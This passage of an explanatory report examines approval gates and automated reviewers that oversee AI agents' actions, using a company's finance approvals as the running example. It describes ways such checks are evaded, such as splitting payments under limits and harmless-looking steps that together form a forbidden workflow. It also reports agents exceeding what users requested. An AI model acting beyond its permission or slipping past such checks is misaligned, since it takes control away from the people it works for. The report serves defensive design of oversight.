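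Some evidence suggests that attention falls this way. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness may not explain all of the drop, because testers who click faster reach 50 prompts sooner, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when each tester saw a dangerous command.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated the problem with 125 actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer catches every harmful action up to a certain number of requests. Each request beyond that number lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%.

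| Requests before the reviewer tires | Harmful actions that get through when asking about everything | Lowest share that gets through | Share of actions to ask about for that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 56% | 64% |
| 25 | 57% | 42% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% | 72% |

In each case, asking about fewer actions stopped more harmful ones. But Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue, not from observing people. The 125 actions were also deliberately difficult, and about two-thirds of them called for approval or a block. The table therefore doesn't show how many prompts a company should send, only that the safest number may be lower than the maximum.

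### Thresholds and cumulative limits

The simplest way to reduce prompts is to set a threshold, so that only actions above a certain amount or of a certain kind need approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that several large companies have adopted or argued for tiers like this. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asks for approval before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some tasks.

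The drawback is that nobody reviews actions below the threshold. If the limit is 1,000 euros, the head of finance never sees a forged invoice for 950.

An amount is also a poor measure of risk for actions that aren't payments. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system that lets agents read data and edit files inside the user's project without approval. Agents need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, because such a write could change their own permissions. For the same reason, the company's gate should require approval before anyone raises the payment limit, even though raising it moves no money.

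Cumulative limits deal with payments that are small individually but large together. Kodathala and colleagues' gate requires a new approval once a user's agents have taken five actions that change something, or spent 200 dollars, within ten minutes. A simulated agent that split 500 dollars into ten payments succeeded every time without this limit and never with it. However, a genuine run of invoices at the end of the month also triggers the limit. A ten-minute window doesn't catch slower spending, so the company needs daily and monthly limits as well.

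Adding up amounts doesn't catch every harmful combination. An agent might copy a customer list into a folder and later share that folder with a contractor, and each step could look reasonable by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. The gate would have to show the approver the earlier step too.

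### Standing grants

A standing grant suits the packaging supplier, which the company has already paid 14 times. The head of finance could approve payments of up to 5,000 euros a month to the supplier's existing account until the end of the year. She would then answer one request instead of perhaps twelve.

She gives up the chance to notice that a particular invoice is wrong, such as one for goods that never arrived. Grants help only when similar actions recur. They made no difference in Kodathala and colleagues' simulated comparison of policies because none of the test tasks repeated a similar action.

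People may also avoid deciding in advance. Yan asked a second group of participants to set four standing rules before the simulated day, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private information. For a third group, a language model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participants.

| | Approves every action | Model clears some actions | Sets standing rules |
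|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The group with standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Counting the time spent setting the rules, they did not reliably save time, although the saving might grow over many days. They also blocked fewer unrequested actions, mainly because they approved more of them when asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

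It isn't clear why. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, but the experiment didn't test that. Yan also recruited some of this group separately, after the initial random assignment. The result is a reason for a company to test standing rules with its own staff before relying on them.

A company should test for itself that permissions end when they are supposed to, whether they expire or are cancelled. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and found that an old task kept its permission to delete files after the user began a new one, contrary to the on-screen warning. If the user later restarted the old task, it could still delete files.

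### Batches and reversible actions

The head of finance could review 40 requests in two batches, at 11 a.m. and 4 p.m., instead of answering each one as it arrives. She would still spend about 13 minutes reading, but she would be interrupted twice instead of 40 times. A request that arrives just after 4 p.m. would wait until the next morning, so urgent requests would need to bypass the batch.

Batches also make it tempting to approve everything at once. The screen should let the approver refuse one payment without delaying the others, and it should list payments to new accounts or for unusual amounts first.

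Another way to batch decisions, used by some coding agents, is to ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* gives the example of Devin, which asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people consider the plans they are asked to approve. But a plan to "pay this month's suppliers" leaves out the account numbers, so approving it can't replace binding each payment to its details.

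Making an action reversible reduces *L* rather than the number of mistakes. If the company could recover 95% of a 10,000-euro loss, only 500 euros would be at stake, and a prompt would cost more than it saved. The gate could move deleted files to a recovery folder or schedule a payment for the next day with an option to cancel. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests that permission prompts show whether the user could undo the action, so that people can save their attention for actions they can't undo.

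This is slower and uses more storage space. It works only if someone notices the mistake in time, and it can't undo sending a confidential file outside the company.

### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer is software, usually a language model, that approves routine requests and blocks suspicious ones or passes them to a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, the agent can read files and edit those in the user's project without review. A model reviews everything else based on the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user.

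Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. In a small sample of 52 cases from real work where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the reviewer missed 17%.

If a reviewer with those error rates screened the company's 2,000 requests and sent the head of finance only the ones it would block, she would see about nine requests over ten weeks. Roughly one in 11 of them would be harmful, compared with one in 2,000 without screening. If she caught 90% of the harmful ones, the two checks together would stop about 75% of harmful actions. Asking her about everything would be safer only if she could still catch more than 75% after reading hundreds of routine requests. Anthropic's testers fell far short of that, although a finance manager with a clear approval screen might do better.

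In the test with 1,053 people, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Participants blocked only six that it had allowed, so combining both checks would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. Adding a human check helps little when people review commands less carefully than the software does and have no extra information. A head of finance may have useful information that the software lacks, such as that the company stopped buying from a supplier last month.

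Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Companies that use an automated reviewer no longer have a person who makes each decision and can answer for it. A flaw in the reviewer can also let the same kind of mistake through repeatedly, whereas two people may notice different things. The reviewer has no advantage over a person in catching a forged invoice if it sees only what the forger wrote. Anthropic itself says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

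### Comparing whole policies

Kodathala and colleagues simulated three approval policies in 21,840 trials. Each session had ten tasks, and every prompt made the simulated approver more likely to approve the next prompt.

| What the gate asks about | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 |
| Everything | 0.35 |
| Amounts and new payees only | 0.31 |

Asking selectively did slightly better than asking about everything, and both did much better than not asking. The difference between 0.31 and 0.35 is no reason to prefer one policy, because the researchers chose how quickly the approver tires, and changing that rate changes how the policies rank.

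The policies failed in different ways. Of the 0.31 under the selective policy, 0.25 came from actions that the gate allowed without requiring approval. A more attentive approver or a clearer screen could have prevented at most the other 0.06. When the gate required approval for every action, the approver could have stopped far more of the attacks but missed them.

A company that requires approval for only some actions therefore needs to check the ones that go through without it. Someone on the finance team could review a random sample of these each week, without delaying any action or interrupting anyone. If the sample includes payments that should never have gone through, the company can lower the approval threshold for that kind of payment and leave the other thresholds unchanged.
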